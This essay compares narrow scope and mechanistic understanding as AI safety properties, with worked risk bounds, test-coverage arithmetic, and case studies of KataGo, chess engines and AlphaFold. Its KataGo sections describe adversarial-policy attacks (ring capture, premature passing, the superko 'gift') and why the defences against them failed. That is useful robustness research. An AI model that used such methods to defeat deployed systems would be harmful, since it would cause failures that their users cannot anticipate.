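# Narrow scope and mechanistic understanding as separate safety properties

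## Narrow scope, understanding and the two parts of risk

A narrow system, such as a chess program or the software in a pacemaker, is built or trained for one task and has a restricted range of inputs and outputs. Mechanistic understanding is knowledge of how a system's parts produce its behaviour, good enough to predict what the system will do on inputs nobody has tried. In debates about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), people sometimes treat the two as the same property because they assume that the makers of a small, single-purpose tool must understand how it works.

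A narrow system need not be well understood. KataGo is a program that only plays Go, and it plays better than any human, but nobody can tell from its internals which positions it will misjudge. Whether narrowness leads to understanding is therefore a separate question from which of the two does more to limit the harm from malfunction.

Malfunction is behaviour that a system's makers and users did not intend, with no one misusing the system on purpose. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, likewise separates the worry that a model will take harmful actions its creators never intended from the worry that people will use it to build biological or cyber weapons.

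### Four things people mean by "narrow"

The training task is what the developers optimised the system to do, and it is a poor guide to the rest of the system's scope. For example, a large language model is first trained only to predict the next piece of a text, but it ends up accepting anything a person can type.

The inputs a system accepts are a better guide, though even a restricted set can be enormous. A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so the number of possible arrangements, legal or not, has 173 digits. There may be far fewer possible outputs, such as a move, a diagnosis, or a yes or no. Inputs and outputs together make up a system's scope. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is narrow in both its training task and its scope.

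A system also has connected authority, meaning what its outputs can set in motion without a person stepping in. The philosopher Kathleen Creel describes an example in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider register about 600 million particle collisions a second, and sorting algorithms discard all but about 100 of them. Physicists there were considering using deep learning for the sorting, which some of their colleagues called a nightmare. Such a sorter outputs one bit, keep or discard. No person could review its choices at that speed, so a systematic error could make physicists miss a discovery without anyone noticing. If the same sorter ran on a stored copy of the data, it would have the same task, inputs and outputs, but almost no authority.

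The software of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, had a narrow scope but still gave patients fatal overdoses.

### Readable, explained, or merely counted

Knowledge of a system also comes in different kinds. An inspectable system is written in a form that a person can read and trace, whether or not anyone has done so. A correct account of the mechanism goes further and supports predictions. Statistics of past behaviour show how often the system failed, but not why. These kinds of knowledge have no fixed ranking, since a readable program that nobody has read may leave its owners knowing less than a good failure record would.

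Creel divides transparency in a way that helps here. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code brings that algorithm about, which Creel distinguishes from simply being able to read it. Run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, on particular hardware with particular data. Having one does not guarantee the others, and Creel has examples of each going missing:

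- Climate models accumulate "kludges", local patches that make the program work for no principled reason. People wrote every line, yet the patches can change the algorithm that the model as a whole carries out, so functional transparency suffers.
- Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same calculation through two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and the comparison turned up coding errors that their field had not known about. Access to the code had not been enough to find them.
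- Cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes. No amount of study of the algorithm or the code would reveal that.

A neural network is hard to understand for a different reason. Anyone with its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can trace the arithmetic from input to output, at least in a smaller network. But on Creel's account, they don't understand the learned algorithm, meaning why those weights sort images correctly and how much each artificial neuron contributes.

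Philosophers had a term for this before the current wave of AI. Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process "epistemically opaque" to someone at a given time if that person does not then know every element of it that matters for knowing the result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person, given their nature, could never know them all. Humphreys thought most computer simulation was essentially opaque to humans because the computations are too fast and too complex to follow. Creel objects that speed is irrelevant, since one can study the logs afterwards, and attributes the opacity to size and the way the parts interact. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity does not come from the observer's limits.

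For questions about accidents, Humphreys's standard is stricter than necessary. An engineer doesn't need to know *all* the relevant elements if the known ones predict the failures. It is therefore more useful to call a system "opaque" when nobody can currently explain how it works in terms that predict its behaviour. Opacity in this sense comes in degrees and can change over time. This definition also fits Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), where understanding means having an internal model that tracks real regularities in its target and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn intends this account to cover people as well as machines. Someone who has only memorised a system's test results doesn't understand the system in this sense, because those results alone don't let them predict its response to a new input.

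### The four combinations

| | Understood | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A thermostat that works by a bending metal strip | KataGo |
| **General** | The interpreter of a programming language | A large language model |

The thermostat is the easy case. Its strip is made of two metals that expand at different rates, so it bends as it heats up and opens a contact. Because we know this, we can predict what the thermostat will do at temperatures nobody has tried.

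The interpreter, the software that runs programs written in a language such as Python, is the most doubtful entry. People wrote its rules and can state them, but knowing the rules does not let anyone foresee what an arbitrary program will do. The interpreter will run any program it receives, including one that wipes a hospital's records. The only way to find out what some programs do is to run them, and computer scientists have proved that no general method can decide whether any given program will ever stop. It is therefore fair to doubt whether anything fully general can be fully understood, in the sense of being able to predict what it will do. The interpreter belongs in this cell only if "understood" applies to the interpreter itself and not to the programs it runs.

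Large language models are, for now, broad in scope and poorly understood. Amodei describes them as grown more than built, because developers set the conditions of training but don't design the mechanisms that emerge. Mechanistic interpretability is the effort to recover those mechanisms, and its most ambitious version has lost support. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and their colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had turned from reverse-engineering whole models to more immediate problems. Anthropic's team had long aimed at a full account of how its models work, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now also concentrates on work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months.

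There is recent contrary evidence. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire returned in October 2026 to GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023 Cammarata had managed to interpret 1.7% of them. Using modern AI tools, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Nanda objects that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron that looks harmless might play a different part in combination with others. That seems right as far as prediction goes, because labels for individual parts fall well short of an account of what the parts will do together.

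Whether a system's scope affects how hard it is to explain is an open question. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) takes the position that the dataset determines this difficulty. If this is correct, a narrower system would be easier to explain, but someone would still have to explain it.

### Probability times severity

Risk analysts commonly express the risk from a system as a sum over the ways it can fail. If failure $i$ has probability $p_i$ and does harm $s_i$, then

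$$\text{risk} = \sum_i p_i\, s_i .$$

The two factors of risk are severity, which is the harm done when a given failure occurs, and failure rate, which is the probability of failure per use or per hour under stated conditions.

A simple bound follows. Suppose that each use fails with probability at most $p$, and that no single failure costs more than $S$. The expected harm of one use is the chance of failure times the average cost of a failure, so it is at most $pS$. Expectations add, so over $N$ uses

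$$\text{expected harm} \le N \times p \times S .$$

This derivation holds even if the uses are not independent, because averages add whether or not the events are related. But it does assume that the total harm is the sum of the harms from each failure. If all of a city's ambulances lose navigation at once, the damage may be greater than if each lost it on a different day, and multiplying $S$ for one failure by the number of failures could then underestimate the total harm.

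The spread around the average depends on whether the copies fail independently. If 1,000 copies of a controller are each used once, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the expected number of failures is one. If they fail independently, the chance of more than ten failures is roughly one in a hundred million. If instead they all share a fault and meet the triggering input together, none fail in 999 cases out of 1,000, and all 1,000 fail in the remaining case. The average is still one failure, but the loss to plan for rises from a few times $S$ to a thousand times $S$.

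Software is closer to the second case than hardware is. Bearings wear out one at a time. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) notes that software does not wear out and that its faults are there from the beginning. Identical copies have identical faults, so only chance differences in their inputs keep them from failing together.

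Programs written by separate teams can still fail together. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on average 0.0007 times per input, and they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain this partly by the fact that some inputs are hard, so one team's mistake on an input is evidence that another team made one there too. Butler and Finelli show how much the independence assumption matters with an example of three versions that vote, each running once a second and failing once in a million runs. If failures are independent, the system fails about once in a hundred million hours. Without independence, its failure rate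 could be anywhere from zero to about once in a hundred hours.

In terms of the bound, the common answer is that **narrow scope caps $S$ and understanding caps $p$**. If a program can only output Go moves, the worst it can do is lose games. Engineers who know how a program works can find and remove its faults.

The division may be less clean than that. $S$ depends most directly on connected authority, and a system with tiny scope may have a lot of it. Understanding lowers $p$ only if somebody uses it to repair the system or keep it out of service. A narrow range of inputs might also lower $p$, by leaving fewer situations the system can get wrong. Amodei expects interpretability to help "set bounds on the range of possible errors", which concerns $S$ at least as much as $p$.

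Misuse invalidates both parts of the bound. An attacker searches for inputs that cause failures, so a failure rate measured in ordinary use no longer applies. The attacker can also use the outputs in places the makers never connected them to, which raises $S$.

### What failure-free testing is worth

An opaque system still has a record, and a long clean record is evidence. How much evidence is a matter of calculation. If each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Find the value of $p$ at which such luck would be only 5% likely:

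$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

This is the 95% upper limit, meaning that if the true failure rate were any higher, a run of that length with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty. A thousand trials without a failure support a claim of no more than about 3 failures per thousand, which is weaker than many people would guess.

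The same rule applies when testing is measured in hours instead of trials. Littlewood and Strigini cite the usual requirement for civil airliners, which is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of flight (a figure that formally leaves out software faults). They point out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. To support the figure at 95% confidence, testers would need three billion failure-free hours. Running day and night, that would take about 342,000 years on one machine, or 342 years on a thousand machines.

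Other calculations lead to the same conclusion. Butler and Finelli calculate that testers running ten copies of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight should expect to wait 114,155 years for the first failure. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that changes with evidence. An observer who starts with no knowledge of the system's reliability and sees $t$ hours without failure should give even odds that it will survive another $t$ hours, so even odds of surviving a billion hours require a billion hours without failure first.

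All this is the optimistic version, because the rule needs several things to be true:

- The trials are independent, and the failure rate stays constant.
- The test inputs turn up in the same proportions as in real use. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test a program in one environment and work out its reliability in another.
- The testers can tell a wrong answer from a right one every time.
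- Nobody changes the system. A repair can introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired program has to come from running it again.

The need for realistic inputs favours narrow systems, because engineers can roughly predict what a flight computer will encounter, while nobody can list what the public will ask a general chatbot next year.

Some systems can also be tested in a practical amount of time. Butler and Finelli show that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for that first failure falls to 1.32 years, although they doubt that many real-time systems are like this. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

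When a failure rate is too low to measure by testing, confidence in it has to come from other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider an engineer who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand. The engineer must more or less believe the million-hour figure before testing starts. A good track record for the development method does not justify that belief, because after ten successes in ten projects, an observer who began with no knowledge of the method should put the chance of an eleventh at 11 in 12. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program or network satisfies a specification on all inputs in a stated set, can provide stronger evidence. But people write the specification to state what the system should do, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that it may not match the world. Mechanistic understanding could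 also justify confidence, since it predicts behaviour on inputs that no test has reached. The argument that understanding caps $p$ is therefore strongest at these low failure rates.

Putting $3/n$ into the earlier bound limits expected harm over $N$ uses to $3(N/n)S$ after $n$ clean tests. A developer who tests a system as many times as customers will use it can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, an expected loss of no more than three worst-case failures. That is good enough if the worst case is a lost game of Go, but useless if it is a crashed airliner, and no feasible amount of testing would lower the bound enough.

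According to Littlewood and Strigini, the British nuclear industry responded by requiring less reliability from its software. Under its guidelines, engineers could never assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 each time a plant calls on safety-critical software, a level that 30,000 realistic tests without a failure would support. Separate, redundant safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the required safety. One common form is a guard, a simple, separately checked component that blocks or overrides another component's unsafe outputs.

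## Go engines: superhuman at one game, with failures nobody foresaw

If narrow scope brought understanding or reliability, we would expect to see that in Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it (the group's liberties). A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, known as eyes, is normally safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Much of the skill is in judging which groups will survive.

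### How KataGo chooses a move

David Wu, who created KataGo, explains its design in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A neural network takes in a board position, and its two main outputs are a policy (a set of plausible next moves with a probability for each) and a value (each player's estimated chance of winning). A search then tries the suggested moves, runs the network again on the resulting positions, and keeps extending the promising lines. Each step counts as a "visit", so visits per move measure how much KataGo searches before it plays.

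To train its network, KataGo plays against itself, searching at every turn. The network plays better with search than alone, so training adjusts it to predict the moves the search preferred and which player won. The better network improves the search, and the loop repeats. Wu wrote a few inputs by hand, such as a marker for stones that a common running sequence will capture, but most of KataGo's judgement comes from this loop.

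In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) studied a KataGo network whose training had taken the equivalent of over 15,000 days on one V100, a graphics processor used for AI. They estimate that with 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than the best human players. The world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2-1 in July 2026 when given a two-stone handicap, a head start worth about 18.5 points (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). He wasn't confident he could do this consistently.

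Few settings are narrower than Go. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, give several reasons why it should be easy to build a Go system without bad failures. An opponent can only place a stone or pass. Go AIs' average play is already far above human level. And because Go players are always trying to make each other fail, there is no built-in conflict between playing well and resisting a hostile opponent, whereas in image recognition, training for accuracy can reduce robustness to attack, and vice versa.

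### An opponent that amateurs can beat

Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It could make only legal moves and had no access to KataGo's weights, though it could run KataGo's network on any position. Its search resembled KataGo's, except that on the opponent's turns it used KataGo's network to predict the reply. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against later ones, and finally against versions with more search.

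The first attacker this training produced won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. The team blocked that method and repeated the training, which produced a second attacker with a different method. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then closes in on the ring from outside. A human would see the danger and save the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

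| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the ring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The last figure is 36 wins in 50 games, so the true win rate could plausibly be from the high fifties to the low eighties in percent. Search clearly helps, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

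Training the ring attacker took a lot of compute, about 14% as much as training KataGo. The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs. This is good evidence that the attacker exploits a particular weakness in KataGo, since a generally stronger player would have beaten the amateurs too.

People can also use the method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and played the same way without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it nine handicap stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

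Other engines have the same flaw. The attacker loses to amateurs and had trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman engines. Human players have since used the ring method to beat both of these engines, as well as Sai and FineArt. A panel of Go engines that voted on each move would probably give poor protection, because their failures, like those of Knight and Leveson's programs, are not independent.

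KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it. Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited either weakness before they did.

### One repair that held and one that did not

A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the scoring rules KataGo trained with, a player gets no points for an area that still has enemy stones in it, even hopeless ones. Human players usually agree that such stones are dead and remove them. The first attacker left stones in territory that KataGo had all but won. KataGo passed without capturing them, the attacker passed too, and KataGo lost on points.

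Wang and colleagues fixed this with a hand-written rule. KataGo could pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside territory that was already unconditionally its own, so that passing could not change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games against the repaired version. The repaired KataGo was only slightly weaker than the original, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits per move.

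The reason the rule works matters more here than the thousand games. KataGo can no longer pass while passing could lose the game, so no opponent can win that way, including opponents nobody has trained yet. The team only needed to know which action caused the failure and when that action is harmless, and they could work out both from the rules of Go. They did not have to explain why the network favoured passing, and the rule blocks the failure without making the network any less opaque.

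No similar rule was available for rings, because building a ring is often a good idea and whether it survives depends on the fight around it, which KataGo misjudges. Its developers retrained it instead. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring attack already under way. The old attacker's results fell steadily, and it won none of 50 games against one network from May 2023 playing with a little search.

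Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the retrained networks. After another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing rings, which it now set up slightly differently.

Tseng and colleagues tested whether more determined efforts would do better. They looked at three defences:

- **Hand-made positions.** This was the KataGo project's own method, continued for longer. The share of self-play games starting from such positions grew to a few tenths of a percent.
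- **Nine rounds of retraining.** In each round the team trained KataGo against the latest attacker, which was its opponent in 18% of the games, and then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. With enough search, each new version soon beat the attacker it had trained against more than 95% of the time.
- **A different kind of network.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, which mostly passes information between neighbouring points. The team trained a new engine around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

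The transformer engine won two of three games against professionals, according to *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website. Ryan Li won the other with the "flying dagger", a complicated corner pattern that had also troubled earlier engines. KataGo had been trained on hand-made positions to fix that weakness, but the transformer had not.

None of the defences stopped newly trained attackers. The 27% in the second row of the table comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account by FAR.AI, the research institute behind much of this work. The other results in the table come from Tseng and colleagues.

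| Defended engine | Attack | Engine's visits per move | Won by attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Same ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
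| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The 4% is a success for the defence. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% as much computing as the engine it faced, and it rarely won once that engine searched more. But the ninth-round attacker, which used 26% as much computing as the engine, still won often even when the engine searched far more deeply.

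All the attackers from the nine rounds captured rings of stones, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them. Human players find these differences subtle and the variants no harder to defend against, but the retrained engine treated new variants almost as new problems. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the engine to resist a known one. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go engine fully robust.

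Premature passing was a simpler fault, so comparing the two repairs is not perfectly fair. Still, the team could say in advance that the passing rule covered every position, whereas the only way to find out what the retraining covered was to train another attacker.

### What is known about the cause

Wang and colleagues took a position with a ring, changed one stone to break the ring, and compared the numbers that the network computed at each layer. The numbers were similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels (parallel streams of numbers within a layer) differed sharply. The same channels stood out when they compared the original network with a version retrained on ring positions. These comparisons locate the problem, but they don't show what rule the network applies there or which rings it will get wrong. Wang and colleagues present the finding as a starting point for a mechanistic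 explanation.

Wu suggested early on that the network might be miscounting the liberties of ring-shaped groups. In a convolutional network, each point on the board passes information to its neighbours, layer after layer, so the network might count a group's liberties by passing running totals along the stones. That works for a group shaped like a branching tree, but around a ring the totals could come back to where they started, and the network would count the same liberties twice or more. Wu had some evidence for this, since editing the position to break the ring removed the misjudgement even when the group inside stayed surrounded. Wu was more than 70% confident that the limits of convolutional networks, together with the rarity of large rings, explained most of the problem.

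The transformer engine is evidence against the first half of that. It doesn't depend on messages between neighbours, yet it had the same weakness, even on boards as small as 11 by 11. The original ring attacker, which was not trained against it, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues point out that a much deeper transformer might do better, but they now suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only a copy of itself may settle on a way of judging groups that nothing in its games pushes it to change.

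In the interview with Go Magic, Wu puts more weight on the rarity of these positions. As a rough test, players consider an eye false if the opponent holds two or more of the four points diagonal to it. The test fails for some rings, such as the two-headed dragon, in which two eyes that both look false keep the group alive. Such shapes hardly ever come up in self-play, so the network misjudges them by extrapolating from ordinary groups. People also find the shape confusing at first, but they usually understand it after a few examples.

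The "gift" attack has a clearer explanation. Go's superko rule forbids recreating an earlier board position. In this attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and when it needs to capture one back, superko forbids it. One of the network's inputs marks the moves that superko makes illegal, but when Wu examined the network's raw outputs on these positions, changing the superko rule made no difference to its predictions. The rule almost never affects who wins, so taking it into account would have improved the network's predictions very little during training.

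This is the closest anyone has come to understanding one of these failures well enough to make predictions. It implies that the network is at risk wherever superko decides a fight. It also fits the finding that this attack weakens faster than ring attacks as KataGo searches more, because the blind spot is only two or three moves deep and search can extend beyond it.

### Where robustness stands in 2026

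The most recent network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and KataGo has improved since then. The project adopted a strong new network in April 2026, and by July the count on its training site had reached 95,347,160 training games. KataGo's published ratings come from games between its own networks, so they measure strength in fairly ordinary play and are of little use for predicting how a network would do against an attacker built to beat it.

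In the interview, which Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". There are too many combinations of ring size, liberties, eyes and neighbouring fights to cover by adding examples. (The conversation may be older than its publication, since the interviewer places the original attack only a year or two back.)

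Nate Morse, a Go teacher, gave a similar view to Lantz in *Go Lives* in August 2026. He says that the obvious ring attack no longer works, but believes that many other weaknesses remain, some of them probably too complicated for people to spot easily. He also says that Shin's victory had nothing to do with such attacks. These are informed opinions, not test results. Someone playing the 2023 attack by hand would probably lose to a current KataGo, but that is little evidence of how a newly trained attacker would do, because earlier versions of KataGo that had learned to beat the old attacks still lost to new ones.

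### Why millions of games gave no warning

According to the $3/n$ rule, a long run of games without a failure should have put a tight limit on KataGo's failure rate. To see what went wrong, let $q$ be the share of games in which a dangerous ring appears, and let $f$ be the chance that KataGo loses the game because of it. The rate of ring failures per game is then

$$p = q f .$$

Testing on ordinary games limits only the product $qf$, where $q$ is the chance that a dangerous ring appears in a game and $f$ is the chance that KataGo then mishandles it. Suppose testers watch a million games and see no ring failure, so $qf$ is at most about 3 in a million. If dangerous rings appear in one game in 100,000, $f$ could still be as high as 0.3. If they appear in one game in a million, the upper limit on $f$ is 3, and since no probability exceeds 1, the testers have learned nothing about how KataGo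 handles rings. An opponent who looks for rings pushes $q$ close to 1, so the failure rate is roughly $f$. At 4,096 visits, Wang and colleagues' attacker won 97.3% of the time.

Testers might miss the problem even if rings were not that rare. Wu guessed that large rings which aren't already safe for other reasons occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. If the true figure were close to that, a million self-play games would contain hundreds of them. But the $3/n$ rule works only if someone recognises a failure when it happens, and in self-play both sides use the same network. If one side wrongly treats a ring as safe, the other side probably does too and never attacks it, so the game ends normally and nobody notices the mistake.

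Games that start from ring positions would have been a much better test. A thousand of those without a failure would have put an upper bound of about 0.3% on $f$ itself, at least for the kinds of rings in the sample. But testers have to know that rings are worth testing, and before the attack hardly anyone did. This is one practical use for mechanistic understanding, since someone who knew how the network judged groups might have known where to look. Without that knowledge, testers can train an attacker instead, which worked in this case with 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

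KataGo rarely failed for the people who used it between 2019 and 2022, because dangerous rings rarely came up in their games. That low failure rate depended on the opponents as well as the program, so it no longer held once players learned to exploit these rings, although KataGo itself had not changed. Looking for an opponent's weaknesses is a normal part of playing Go, so these players were not misusing the program.

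### What the failures cost

Against the ring attacker, KataGo's failure rate $p$ rose from nearly zero to nearly one, but the expected harm was still negligible because a lost game has negligible severity $S$. This is about as favourable a case as possible for the half of the common answer that says narrow scope limits severity.

The harm a Go engine can do depends on what people connect its moves to. The Korea Times reports that for the match against Shin, the organisers offered a bonus of 50 million won (about $36,000) for each KataGo loss and a luxury car for two losses. KataGo's inputs and outputs were the same as before, but a defeat now cost somebody money. The organisers had fixed the amount beforehand, so they knew the worst case. Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving vehicles could have dire consequences. A trading program might have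 even fewer possible outputs than a Go engine, perhaps just buy, sell or wait. People are protected from KataGo's mistakes mainly because it controls almost nothing outside the game.

Many players also study with KataGo, and they can learn the wrong lesson from a position it misjudges, with no opponent to expose the mistake. Morse told Lantz that weaker players are now far too sure that a move is right if KataGo's analysis supports it. The harm to each player is tiny, but they can all pick up the same error from the same network.

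### Chess engines before and after neural networks

Chess lets us compare programs that do the same task but differ in how well people can understand them. Deep Blue, the IBM program that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, judged positions with an evaluation that its engineers had designed by hand. Those engineers could have stated exactly what every number in the program meant and predicted with some confidence how changing one would affect its play, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI critics Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

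That is the critics' description, offered as a contrast with modern AI, and IBM's engineers might have put it more modestly. Even if it is right, the engineers could not foresee Deep Blue's moves. Each move came out of a search through far too many positions for anyone to follow, so they had to run the program to find out what it would play. But they could trace a bad judgement to a particular term in the evaluation and change that term.

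Stockfish, the leading chess engine today, also used to have a hand-written evaluation, which its developers replaced with a neural network from 2020 onward. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, is up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18. That gap means an expected score of about 56%, and the new version wins more than three times as many pairs of games as it loses to the old one. Both versions use networks, so this measures recent progress, not the gain from giving up the hand-written evaluation.

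Some of Stockfish is still readable. People write the search and choose which features of a position the network receives, such as pairs of pawns. Version 19 also has a stricter hand-written check that stops the program if it is given an invalid position. But the numbers that turn those features into a judgement come from training on hundreds of billions of positions, and the developers took the scores for those positions from another neural network, Leela.

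Deep Blue and Stockfish both take in a chess position and output a move, and the worst either can do by misjudging a position is lose the game. Stockfish's evaluation is much harder to understand than Deep Blue's, but its scope and the severity of its failures are the same. Giving up that understanding for stronger play makes sense in chess, where people mostly want an engine to win.

The lost explanations are hard to recover. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked eight large language models to explain why Stockfish 18 preferred one move to another. Each explanation had to name a feature of the board that was present after the better move and absent after the worse one, in a form that a program could check. They then tested these features on 24 new positions, including some near misses in which the player had begun with the good move but later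 lost the advantage. Each feature's score was its lowest accuracy on any group of positions.

When prompted directly, the models averaged between 3% and 17%. Many of their explanations focused on irrelevant details, such as where the queens stood. A method that first collected general chess ideas and then chose among them raised the averages to between 17% and 30%. Chess masters preferred its explanations about 60% of the time, but with only 232 responses, that preference could be due to chance.

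Press and Golubev measure whether an idea separates good positions from bad ones, and they explicitly distinguish this from reproducing Stockfish's internal reasoning. Even an idea with a perfect score would not show how Stockfish works. A player might learn something useful from it, but an engineer could not use it to predict which positions Stockfish will misjudge.

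## AlphaFold: one task, partly explained

KataGo's mistakes affect only a game of Go, but biologists and drug companies act on the output of AlphaFold, a family of models that Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which are called residues once they are in the chain. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months, while AlphaFold usually predicts one within minutes or hours. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) reports that AlphaFold's public database holds predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

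### What people chose and what training supplied

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) introduced AlphaFold 2, which takes in a protein's sequence and an alignment, a set of related sequences lined up position by position. If two positions tend to mutate together, the residues there probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold 2 outputs a 3D position for each atom and a confidence score for each residue. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler et al., 2024) introduced AlphaFold 3, which also accepts DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs, and predicts how they all fit together.

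This scope is narrow but large. The 20 standard amino acids can form about $20^{100} \approx 10^{130}$ different proteins of only 100 residues.

People designed AlphaFold's overall architecture. In AlphaFold 2, one module turns the alignment into a table with a list of numbers for every pair of residues, and another turns the table into a shape. The network can then repeat the process with its predicted shape as an input, which its designers call recycling. AlphaFold 3 replaces the shape-building module with a diffusion model, which starts from random atom positions and removes the noise step by step.

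The designers also chose the training data, and in AlphaFold 3 they added some rules by hand. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf, 2025) describes how AlphaFold 3 generates several candidate structures and ranks them. The ranking includes a penalty for overlapping atoms from different chains and a bonus for structures that leave more of the protein exposed.

Training set the network's weights, which determine whatever meaning the numbers in the pair table have. The designers knew what the table was for, but not how the network would use it.

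### Moving a hairpin from one protein to another

Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, looked inside three related models. OpenFold is a reimplementation of AlphaFold 2, Boltz-1 has a design like AlphaFold 3's, and ESMFold uses a language model trained on protein sequences instead of an alignment. The team studied how these models predict which of two common local shapes part of a protein will take. One is a pair of helices joined by a turn, and the other is a hairpin, in which the chain doubles back so that two strands lie side by side.

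The researchers ran a "donor" protein with a hairpin and a "target" protein with helices through the same model. Partway through the target's run, they replaced the model's internal numbers for the helices with the donor's numbers for the hairpin, then checked whether the predicted shape had a hairpin there. They also did the reverse. They ran about 10,000 of these experiments on 200 targets. When they replaced the numbers in all 48 blocks (the repeated processing stages in the middle of the network), about 40% of the swaps produced the donor's shape.

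They repeated the roughly 4,000 successful swaps one block at a time, which separated two stages:

- **Early blocks.** Swapping the numbers for single residues worked only in about the first eight blocks. In these blocks the models copy chemical information about the residues into the pair table. When the team cut that connection, the swap stopped working.
- **Late blocks.** Swapping the pair table worked from about block 25 and best near block 35. In Boltz-1 it worked almost throughout, probably because that model stops writing from residues to pairs early on.

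One of the chemical signals is electric charge. Opposite charges on facing strands help hold natural hairpins together. Lu and colleagues averaged the internal numbers for positively charged residues and subtracted the average for negatively charged ones to get a direction representing charge. Shifting one helix towards positive and the other towards negative along this direction produced hairpins, mainly when they did this in early blocks. Giving both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge moved them about 10 ångströms (a billionth of a metre) apart, as electrical repulsion would.

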